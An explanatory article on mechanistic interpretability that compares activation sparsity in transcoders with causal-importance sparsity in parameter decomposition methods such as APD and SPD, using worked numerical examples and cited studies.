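# Activation sparsity and causal-importance sparsity as definitions of a sparse mechanism

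## What it means to break a layer into sparsely used parts

Activation sparsity and causal-importance sparsity are two standards for judging whether researchers have broken a neural network into sensible parts. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from a trained network's numbers, the procedure the network carries out. There are millions or billions of these numbers, and none are labeled, so researchers start by decomposing the network into parts simple enough to study one at a time. A good decomposition should leave most parts idle on any given input. For example, the parts of a language model that handle Polish surnames should not affect how it completes a line of Python. Under activation sparsity, a part is idle when it does not activate, whereas under causal-importance sparsity, it is idle when removing it would not change the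 network's answer.

### The MLP layer and its neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A series of layers updates this vector, and the model then converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Attention layers move information between positions, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. Most comparisons between activation sparsity and causal-importance sparsity concern MLP layers.

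An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The $b$ terms are constant offsets, or biases. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Another is GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer model as a test case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In that model, $x$ and $y$ each have 768 entries and the middle stage has 3,072, so each matrix has about 2.4 million weights.

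The entries of $x$, $y$ and the middle stage are activations, which change with every input. The entries of the matrices are weights, or parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing the result.

Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle stage belongs to a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less suitable as parts to study than they first appear. Forcing fewer of them to fire does not fix this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, describes a one-layer model trained under so much pressure towards sparse firing that sometimes only one neuron fired on an input. One such neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns,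 where the model predicted words like "was", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", where it predicted "acy". The model used the difference in strength to choose between these predictions. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues concede in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), but it is longer than it needs to be and its parts have mixed meanings.

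Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks that rebuild an activation vector from a few active units. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had earlier compared neurons with the latents, or units, of a transcoder, a wide, sparsely firing network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. They studied how GPT-2 small completes a range of years ("from 1737 to 17...") and kept only the most relevant neurons or latents in one MLP layer. When they kept fewer than 24, neurons preserved less of the behaviour than latents did. The two results are compatible because they concern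 different tasks and different ways of choosing neurons. Finding a few neurons that control one behaviour also doesn't establish what else each of those neurons does.

### Superposition and interference

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in Korean", as a direction in activation space. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. A network in superposition represents more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap.

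Three directions in a plane are enough to show the mechanics. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use

$$w_1=(1,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The inner product of any two of them is $-\tfrac12$. To store features, add up the directions of those present. To find out later which were present, take the inner product of the stored vector with each direction and apply ReLU.

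| Features present | Stored vector | Readings along $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | $(1,\ 0)$ | $1,\ -\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12$ | $1,\ 0,\ 0$ |
| First and second | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ -1$ | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 0$ |
| All three | $(0,\ 0)$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ |

The two readings of $-\tfrac12$ in the first row are interference, meaning small unwanted contributions from parts whose directions overlap with those in use. ReLU sets them to zero, so the layer recovers a single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it still recovers the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are present, every output is zero. The scheme works only if few features occur together, which is why superposition relies on sparsity.

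Interference can also be positive, in which case ReLU alone does not remove it. For example, five directions arranged as a pentagon each overlap with their neighbours by about 0.31. A bias of about $-0.31$ reduces those false readings to zero, but also weakens the true one to 0.69. The toy networks trained by Elhage and colleagues learned a similar solution, with a slight negative bias and longer vectors to make up the loss.

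More dimensions make the packing much easier. Among any three unit vectors in a plane, the largest overlap is at least $\tfrac12$, but for 10,000 directions in 768 dimensions the same lower bound falls to about 0.035. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a layer of this form can recover any set of present features, provided that the set's size is at most on the order of $\sqrt d$, the directions are as evenly spaced as possible, and each feature is either on or off. These results are for idealised layers, and how far they apply to a full language model is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would generalise from small networks trained on synthetic data.

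### Parts of a weight matrix, and how to remove one

Weights can be split up as well as activations. The simplest non-zero matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product of two vectors, $P = u v^\top$. Its effect on an input is

$$P x = (v^\top x)\,u .$$

The matrix $uv^\top$ measures how much of the direction $v$ the input $x$ contains, which is the number $v^\top x$, and outputs $u$ multiplied by that number. Nothing else in the input affects the output. For instance, with $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(0,2)$, the input $(3,5)$ gives $(0,6)$, and changing the 5 would not change the result. When such a matrix is one piece of a larger weight matrix, it is called a subcomponent, $v$ is its read vector, $u$ is its write vector, and $v^\top x$ is its read-out.

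Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, usually in infinitely many ways. For example, the $2\times2$ identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of two pieces, one for each axis. It is also the sum of three pieces, $\tfrac23 w_i w_i^\top$, one for each corner of the triangle above. Both decompositions have parameter faithfulness, the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights, and nothing in the matrix favours one over the other. Cao and colleagues stress this ambiguity in real models, where we cannot tell from the weights alone which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses. Selecting a decomposition therefore requires another criterion, and sparsity is the main candidate.

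To test whether a piece matters on some input, an experimenter removes it and runs the model again, which is called ablation. The experimenter multiplies the piece by a mask, a factor between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves the piece alone, 0 removes it, and ½ removes half of it. On the input $(1,0)$, the pieces of the three-piece identity write $(0.67, 0)$, $(0.17, -0.29)$ and $(0.17, 0.29)$, which add up to $(1,0)$. Removing the second piece changes the output to $(0.83, 0.29)$, and removing half of it gives $(0.92, 0.14)$. Removing both the second and third pieces gives $(0.67, 0)$, which is too short but points in the right direction because the two sideways errors cancel.

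*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) sets a strict rule because of this kind of cancellation. If some pieces are unimportant on an input, removing all of them, only a few, or a different fraction of each should leave the model's output the same. The rule applies to the network's final output, and later layers can remove much of the change in an earlier layer's output. For example, projecting $(0.83, 0.29)$ onto the three triangle directions and applying ReLU gives 0.83, 0 and 0, so a later layer that does this would still detect only the first feature.

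### Counting parts and scoring a reconstruction

The active count is the average number of parts in use per input or token position. Papers write it as $L_0$, after the notation $\|x\|_0$ for the number of non-zero entries in a vector. If a decomposition uses one part at the first position, four at the second and one at the third, its active count over the three positions is 2. The count means little unless we know how much of the network it covers, because a count of 30 for one matrix describes a very different decomposition from a count of 30 for a whole model.

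A low count is also easy to get by leaving out things that matter, so researchers report it with a measure of how well the parts in use reproduce the original. The local measure is the squared distance between the layer's true output and the reconstruction. The other is how much the whole model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the layer's output.

Two quantities are standard for the second purpose. Cross-entropy loss is the average, over many positions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. The small model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a loss of 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's whole distribution $q$ over next tokens has moved from the original distribution $p$. It is the sum $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero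 only when the two distributions agree. Suppose the original model puts 60% on "her" and 40% on "his", and the altered one puts 60% on "her", 30% on "his" and 10% on "its". If the next word is "her", cross-entropy at that position does not change, while KL divergence is 0.12.

The local score and the prediction scores can rank the same two reconstructions differently. Squared error weights every direction of the output equally, but later layers may amplify a small error in one direction and be unaffected by a large error in another. Transcoder training normally uses the local score, while the methods of Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues train mainly on the model's final output. This pairing is customary but not necessary, since Cao and colleagues fit pieces of a weight matrix to that matrix's own output.

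### Firing and being needed

A decomposition is sparse when few of its parts are in use at once, but transcoders and parameter decomposition define "in use" differently. A transcoder latent is in use when it fires, meaning its activation is above zero, which anyone can check by reading one number inside the transcoder. A piece of a parameter decomposition is in use when the model's output on that input depends on it, and the evidence is how the output changes when the piece is removed. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single component, a vector in the network's parameter space that may extend over many neurons and several layers. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on text that draws on the fact, but setting them to zero along it should have no effect on other text.

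A subcomponent can be active without being causally important. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) point out that a subcomponent may interact strongly with the activations at its own layer and have its effect suppressed by other parts of the network in later layers. They also expect superposition to produce more interactions than the output depends on.

The firing criterion was the first to be applied to MLP layers. In January 2024 Anthropic suggested training a sparse model to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It reported that the resulting features were interpretable, but could not yet tell whether they were better than those of a sparse autoencoder. A 2023 code repository had proposed something similar under the name "MLP stretchers". Dunefsky and colleagues developed the idea in June 2024 under the name "transcoder", using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

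Establishing that a piece is needed is much harder, because with thousands of pieces there are too many combinations of removals to try. Parameter decomposition methods have largely developed as ways around this problem. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the top few and trains those to reproduce the output. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but every component took as much memory as the entire network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. It replaced full-size components with rank-one subcomponents, and gradient estimates with a learned prediction of each subcomponent's causal importance, a value from 0 to 1 for how much of it must be kept. Training checks these predictions by applying random masks.

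Random masks can miss the one harmful combination of removals, so the adversarial successor of 2026 searches for such combinations deliberately. It is abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. It appeared in May with a *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work. The team applied VPD to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and trained transcoders on the same model for comparison.

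## Activation sparsity: counting the latents that fire

A transcoder has the same layout as the MLP layer it imitates, but its middle stage is much wider and training keeps most of it at zero. For an input $x$ it computes

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}},\qquad a=\sigma(z),\qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The first matrix is the encoder. Each row is the direction that one latent reads from the input, and the latent's pre-activation $z_i$ is the inner product of that row with $x$, plus a bias. The function $\sigma$ maps each pre-activation to an activation $a_i$, which is zero for most latents. A latent fires when $a_i$ is above zero. The second matrix is the decoder, and each column is the direction that one latent writes. The output $\hat y$ is the sum of the firing latents' write directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant.

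In the original transcoders of 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU for $\sigma$ and trained the matrices to minimise

$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i ,$$

where $y$ is the MLP layer's true output. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting for a lower penalty. A sparse autoencoder uses the same equations but has to rebuild its own input $x$.

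### One forward pass

This example uses a transcoder with four latents, two inputs and two outputs. Every encoder bias is $-0.5$, the decoder bias is zero, and the input is $(2,\ 0.4)$.

| Latent | Reads | Inner product with input | After bias | Activation | Writes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,\ 0)$ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(1.5,\ 1.5)$ |
| 2 | $(0,\ 1)$ | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | $(0,\ 2)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |
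| 3 | $(0.5,\ 1)$ | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $(0,\ -1)$ | $(0,\ -0.9)$ |
| 4 | $(-1,\ 1)$ | −1.6 | −2.1 | 0 | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |

The contributions add up to $(1.5,\ 0.6)$. If the MLP layer's true output is $(1.6,\ 0.5)$, the squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is $0.1\times(1.5+0.9)=0.24$, so the total loss is 0.26. Two latents fire, so the active count on this input is 2.

Latent 2's read direction has an overlap of only 0.4 with the input, which could easily be interference from the features that latents 1 and 3 detect. The bias and ReLU together require an overlap of more than 0.5, so latent 2 writes nothing and does not count as in use. Without this threshold, it would have added $(0,\ 0.8)$ to the output, and 0.8 is larger than the output's entire second entry. The threshold therefore both determines which latents are in use and removes interference from the rest. A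 rank-one piece of a weight matrix has no such threshold, so it writes something whenever its read-out is not exactly zero.

The threshold filters by size alone, so it would also remove a genuine signal of 0.4. As in the pentagon, the negative bias also weakens the signals that pass, so latent 1 has an overlap of 2 but fires at 1.5. JumpReLU avoids this weakening by leaving a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and setting it to zero otherwise. With $\theta=0.5$ and no bias, latents 1 and 3 would fire at 2 and 1.4. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with a separate learned threshold for each latent. They did this for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

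### Ways of keeping the count low

Training cannot minimise the number of firing latents by ordinary gradient descent, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves that number exactly where it was. The penalty $\lambda\sum_i a_i$, known as an L1 penalty, is a substitute that does have a useful gradient. But it acts on the size of the activations, and this causes shrinkage. Suppose that a single latent fires, that its write direction has length 1, and that perfect reconstruction needs an activation of $a^*$. The loss is $(a-a^*)^2+\lambda a$, which is smallest at

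$$a=a^*-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, a latent that should fire at 1.5 fires at 1.3, and one that should fire at 0.5 fires at 0.3. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the shrinkage but lets more latents fire. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, say this tradeoff motivated most later designs. They also point out that halving a latent's activation and doubling its write direction halves the penalty without changing the output. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the write directions.

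An L1 penalty also treats one latent firing at 3 the same as three latents firing at 1. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) came closer to a true count by multiplying each activation by the length of the latent's write direction and a constant, then applying tanh. Tanh levels off at 1, so once a latent fires strongly, firing harder adds almost nothing to the penalty. McDougall and colleagues penalised the count itself, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds. Their penalty grows with the square of the difference between the count and a target, which ranged from 10 to 150 latents per token for single-layer transcoders.

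TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink the activations it keeps. Its weakness is that every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK pools the activations from a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n\times k$ largest, so only the average number per token is fixed. For example, suppose the four-latent transcoder gets a second input, $(0.8,\ 0.3)$, on which latents 1 and 3 fire at 0.3 and 0.2. With $k=1$, TopK keeps the 1.5 from the first input and the 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 1.5 and 0.9, both from the first input, and leaves the second with no active latents. In one of the autoencoders that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Bushnaq and colleagues used BatchTopK for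 the transcoders that they compared with VPD.

After training, whether a latent fires should not depend on the other texts in the batch, so researchers replace the pooled selection with a fixed threshold. Bussmann and colleagues set a single threshold for all latents by taking the smallest surviving activation in each batch and averaging it over many batches. This replacement can hurt performance. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to later layers as well as their own. In the table, error is the share of the variance in the MLP outputs that the reconstruction does not explain, and a dead latent is one that did not fire in about 8 million tokens.

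| Rule | Active latents per token, all layers | Unexplained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, penalty around a target | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| TopK, 10 latents in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK over all layers together | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| BatchTopK, pooled selection in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
| BatchTopK, fixed thresholds afterwards | 289 | 29.04% | not reported |

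BatchTopK did best in training, but not after it switched to fixed thresholds. Zhuo and colleagues estimated each latent's threshold from the batches in which it fired. Latents are unusually active in those batches, so the thresholds were too high and too few latents fired. JumpReLU had the largest error even though it used the most latents per token. Its count stayed above the target because its penalty weakens as the count approaches the target. About two-fifths of its latents were dead, which left a much smaller usable dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues also found that many latents die if the penalty reduces the count too fast, so the size of the gap may partly reflect tuning. Other comparisons are more favorable to JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues regard it as slightly better than the alternatives for sparse autoencoders, and Bussmann and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 2B it usually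 damaged the model's predictions less than BatchTopK did, despite a larger squared error.

Under TopK and BatchTopK, the experimenter sets the number of active latents. If $k=64$, a transcoder's use of 64 latents per token is not a discovery about the network. The informative result is how much error remains at that count. Even the distribution of latents over layers depends on the selection rule. With 360 latents that could fall in any layer, the transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues used about 14 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, and fewer than one on average in the last layer.

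### Skip connections and cross-layer latents

Counts are also hard to compare when one transcoder does part of its work outside the latents. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that runs directly from input to output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{skip}}\,x .$$

This matrix takes over the linear part of the MLP layer's behaviour, where the output changes in fixed proportion to the input. Sparse latents are inefficient at reproducing linear behaviour. To pass on a number $v$ that may be positive or negative, ReLU latents need a pair, since $v=\text{ReLU}(v)-\text{ReLU}(-v)$, and one of the two fires whenever $v$ is not zero. Copying a vector of 768 entries exactly would therefore take 768 active latents on almost every token, while the skip matrix can do it with none. McDougall and colleagues argue that this leaves the latents to represent structure that is new or nonlinear.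 *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that skip transcoders damaged the model's predictions less than sparse autoencoders did for a given level of interpretability. However, the active count excludes the skip matrix, which is dense and used on every input. A skip transcoder with a count of 50 may therefore leave much more of the layer unexplained by latents than a plain one with the same count.

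Cross-layer transcoders change what a single latent stands for. A per-layer transcoder has latents that read from one MLP layer's input and write to that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads at one layer but has a separate write direction for that layer and each later one, so the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

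For a 36-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder needs 666 decoder matrices instead of 36, but it gives shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the chain may be how the model really works. Suppose that layer 3 detects a property and layer 5 uses the result to compute a second. Two latents, one for each step, would describe this accurately. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single latent that reads at layer 3 and writes both results, which halves the count but hides that the second step depends on the first. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed this happening in a toy model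 of Boolean logic, where the true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a deep circuit with a sum of shallow ones that produced the same behaviour.

### The advantages of counting what fires

With fixed thresholds, whether a latent fires depends only on the layer's input at that token position. One matrix multiplication and a comparison with the thresholds therefore determine which latents fire, without running the rest of the model or removing anything. Training the latents takes far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

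Latents also make connections between layers easy to calculate. If latent $i$ writes $d_i$ and a latent $j$ in a later layer reads $e_j$, Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only $a_i$ depends on the text. For example, latent 1 above writes $(1,1)$, so it adds $1.5\times0.7=1.05$ to the pre-activation of a later latent that reads $(0.5,\ 0.2)$. The factor of 0.7 is the same for every input. The strength of a connection that runs through an MLP layer's own neurons, however, changes with the input.

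This is the basis of circuit tracing, which follows contributions from latent to latent until they reach the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million latents, of which an average of 235 fired per token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used per-layer transcoders on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest of these models continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", and they found that latents for "accountant" were already firing before the article appeared. Setting such latents to zero made the correct "an" less likely, which is evidence that the model had selected the noun first, something the firing alone would not have established.

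### What the count leaves open

A latent that fires need not affect the model's answer. In the worked example, if later layers ignored the second entry of the output, latent 3 would have no effect but would still count. In practice, many latents that fire have little effect. Ameisen and colleagues could typically discard about 90% of the nodes in a traced circuit, most of them active latents, and lose only 20% of the explained behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and passed their output through a trained linear map. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original than one built from transcoders, even though its squared error was much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the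 neurons, because the linear map's training objective included KL divergence and the standard transcoder objective does not. McDougall and colleagues did fine-tune a few of their transcoders with an objective that includes it.

The latents also don't have to correspond to anything in the weights, because the loss contains the layer's inputs and outputs but neither $W_{\text{in}}$ nor $W_{\text{out}}$. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note by Olah (2025), gives an example of how sparsity can make this worse. The layer to be imitated takes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately. Most training inputs are random, but 5% are the same vector, which has 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. A faithful transcoder would use three latents on that vector. The trained one memorised the vector with a single latent that detects all of it and produces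 the full output, while the latents for the three separate entries rotated so that they don't fire on it. This lowers the active count from three to one, with little error on the training data. But if the first entry then drops from 1 to 0.5, the memorised latent fires more weakly and all three outputs fall, whereas in the original layer only one output changes.

Olah found that such latents form only when an input is repeated and there is pressure towards sparsity. In the toy model, a penalty for responding differently from the original layer to small input changes largely removed the problem. It is less clear how strong the penalty should be in a real network, where superposition produces small responses that a good explanation should perhaps leave out.

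Real transcoders show a related instability. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. With about 32,000 latents per transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With about 1 million, only 22,000 did, and many of those were near-copies of single neurons. If most latents depend on the starting values, it is hard to regard them all as parts of the network.

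The active count also does not limit the size of the dictionary, the full set of latents. Both of these widths used $k=64$, so the count was the same although one dictionary was about thirty times as large as the other. Picking out one latent from 300,000 takes about 18 bits of information, and picking one from 30 million takes about 25, but each adds one to the count. A larger dictionary can therefore offer a more specialised latent for each situation without increasing the active count, which allows feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace one broad one.

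## Causal-importance sparsity: counting the weight pieces that are needed

The pieces of a parameter decomposition must add up to the original weights, so adding a piece means changing the others, whereas a transcoder's dictionary can grow freely. Braun and colleagues explain that parameter decomposition filters out interference by testing whether a piece influences the network's output, instead of using a threshold.

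### The strict definition of an unneeded piece

Let $\theta$ be the full list of a network's weights and $f(x\mid\theta)$ its output on the input $x$. A decomposition is a set of components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ that satisfies

$$\theta=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c .$$

On each input, every component gets a label $s_c(x)$, which is 1 if the component is needed and 0 if it is not. A simple way to test the labels is to remove all the unneeded components at once and see whether the output stays the same:

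$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_c s_c(x)\,P_c\Big)\approx f(x\mid\theta).$$

Braun and colleagues adopted a stricter condition for attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component gets a mask $m_c$, and the output must stay the same for every permitted combination of masks:

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_c m_c\,P_c\Big)\approx f(x\mid\theta)\quad\text{whenever } s_c(x)\le m_c\le 1 .$$

A needed component keeps a mask of 1, while an unneeded one can have any mask from 0 to 1. With two unneeded components, the permitted masks fill a square. The simple test checks only the corner where both masks are 0, but the strict condition applies to every point in the square.

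A network with a single weight, $y=2x$, shows why the strict condition matters. Suppose we split the weight into three components, 2, 2 and −2, and label the first as needed on positive inputs, the second as needed on negative inputs, and the third as never needed. This passes the simple test. For example, on the input 3, removing the second and third components together leaves the correct output of 6. But the output becomes 12 if we remove only the third, 0 if we remove only the second, and 9 if we remove all of the third and half of the second. Under the strict condition, all three components are needed on every input except zero, so the active count is 3, compared with 1 if we leave the weight whole.

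Braun and colleagues justify the strict condition with a larger version of this trick. The components are a set of expert networks, each of which does one of the original network's tasks by an unrelated method, plus a last component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The components sum to the original weights, and a single expert is enough for each input, so the decomposition passes the simple test with a count of 1 even though it explains nothing about the original network. The strict condition rules it out because removing the last component while keeping the experts would change the output.

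The strict condition is useful only if a network's mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space, which Braun and colleagues call the assumption of parameter linearity. Theoretical constructions of computation in superposition satisfy it, apart from errors about as large as the network's interference. Whether trained language models satisfy it is an empirical question. Braun and colleagues tested the assumption on a toy network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons across two layers, which they had trained to compute $x+\text{ReLU}(x)$ for each input. They switched on one input and removed half of the components, in 10,000 random combinations. Components that belonged to other inputs had little influence on the output, as the assumption predicts.

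Ten thousand unneeded pieces can be fully removed in $2^{10{,}000}$ different combinations, not counting partial removals, so the three main methods can only estimate whether the strict condition holds.

### Gradient attribution and the top $k$

APD estimates how much each component matters from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in each weight. The attribution of component $c$ is

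$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_j\frac{\partial f_o(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\,P_{c,j}\Big)^2},$$

where $j$ runs over all the weights and $o$ over the network's $d$ outputs. The inner sum estimates how much output $o$ would change if we removed the component. The rest of the formula combines these estimates into one number, the root mean square over all outputs.

APD then runs a reduced network with only the $k$ components that have the largest attributions, and training adjusts these to match the original output. Two other loss terms make the components add up to the original weights and keep each one simple (low rank and extending over few layers). Like BatchTopK transcoders, APD pools its selection over a batch, so $k$ is an average. APD only runs the reduced network with all the unselected components removed together, which corresponds to the simple test. Its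 only information about the effect of removing individual components comes from the attributions.

These attributions are first-order estimates, which assume that the slope at the current weights stays the same as the component is reduced to zero. For $y=2x$ the estimate is exact, because the output is proportional to the weight. It can be badly wrong in an attention layer, which uses a function called softmax to turn scores into attention weights that add up to one. Suppose there are two positions, and one component raises the first position's score to 10 above the second's. The first position then receives an attention weight of 0.99995. The slope at this point is 0.000045, so the estimated change in attention weight from removing the component is $10\times0.000045=0.00045$. Removing it actually makes the scores equal and lowers the attention weight to 0.5, a change more than a thousand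 times as large.

A softmax in this flat region is called saturated, and Braun and colleagues cite saturation as a known failure case for gradient attribution. A component that entirely determines where a layer attends could get a low attribution and fall outside the top $k$. Other components would then be trained to perform its function. Gradient attribution also takes a lot of compute for networks with many outputs, since it needs a separate backward pass for each one. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed has 50,277 outputs, one for each possible next token.

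Choosing $k$ is also difficult. In a one-layer version of the toy network, each of the 100 inputs is on 1% of the time, so on average one is on. Setting $k=1$ to match this average led more of the components to handle two inputs each, because some batches have more active inputs. Braun and colleagues therefore used $k=1.28$, which was enough for almost every batch. This left room for extra components in most batches, and APD used it to spread the computation for some inputs over several components. When they allowed only one component per example, the errors on those inputs were large.

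Limiting each component to rank one in each layer almost removed the problem in the two-layer network. For a language model, however, we don't know how many components an input should need, and APD requires that number, $k$, in advance. As with a TopK transcoder, we then set the active count instead of discovering it. In the paper on stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that a poor choice of $k$ had also led APD to divide the toy network's output matrix incorrectly.

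### Learned importances and random masks

SPD does away with both the gradient estimates and $k$. The causal importance $g$ of each rank-one subcomponent sets the lowest value that its mask can take:

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If $g=1$, the mask is always 1. If $g=0$, the mask equals $r$ and can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g=0.95$, the claim is that we can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent without affecting the output.

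At each training step, SPD draws a value of $r$ for every subcomponent, multiplies the subcomponents by their masks and runs the network with the resulting weights. The loss has a term for the difference between this output and the original one, and a penalty

$$\beta\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

on the importances. If every importance were 1, the output would be correct but the penalty would be as large as possible. If every importance were 0, there would be no penalty, but random masks on every subcomponent would ruin the output. Training looks for the lowest importances that still protect the output. It adjusts the subcomponents at the same time, together with a separate predictor that supplies the importances.

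The following example traces one draw of the masks. A layer has three outputs, each with its own subcomponent, and applies ReLU after adding biases of 0, −1 and 1.

| | Subcomponent 1 | Subcomponent 2 | Subcomponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Contribution to its output | 3.0 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| Bias | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Original output after ReLU | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal importance $g$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
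| Random number $r$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mask $m$ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Masked contribution | 3.0 | 0.32 | −1.2 |
| Masked output after ReLU | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any part of subcomponent 1 would reduce the first output, so its importance is 1. Subcomponent 2 contributes at most 0.8, too little to overcome a bias of −1, so its importance is 0 even though its read-out is well above zero. Subcomponent 3 keeps the third output from becoming positive. This requires $1-2m\le 0$, so at least half of the subcomponent must remain, and its importance is 0.5. With these importances, no draw of $r$ changes the outputs.

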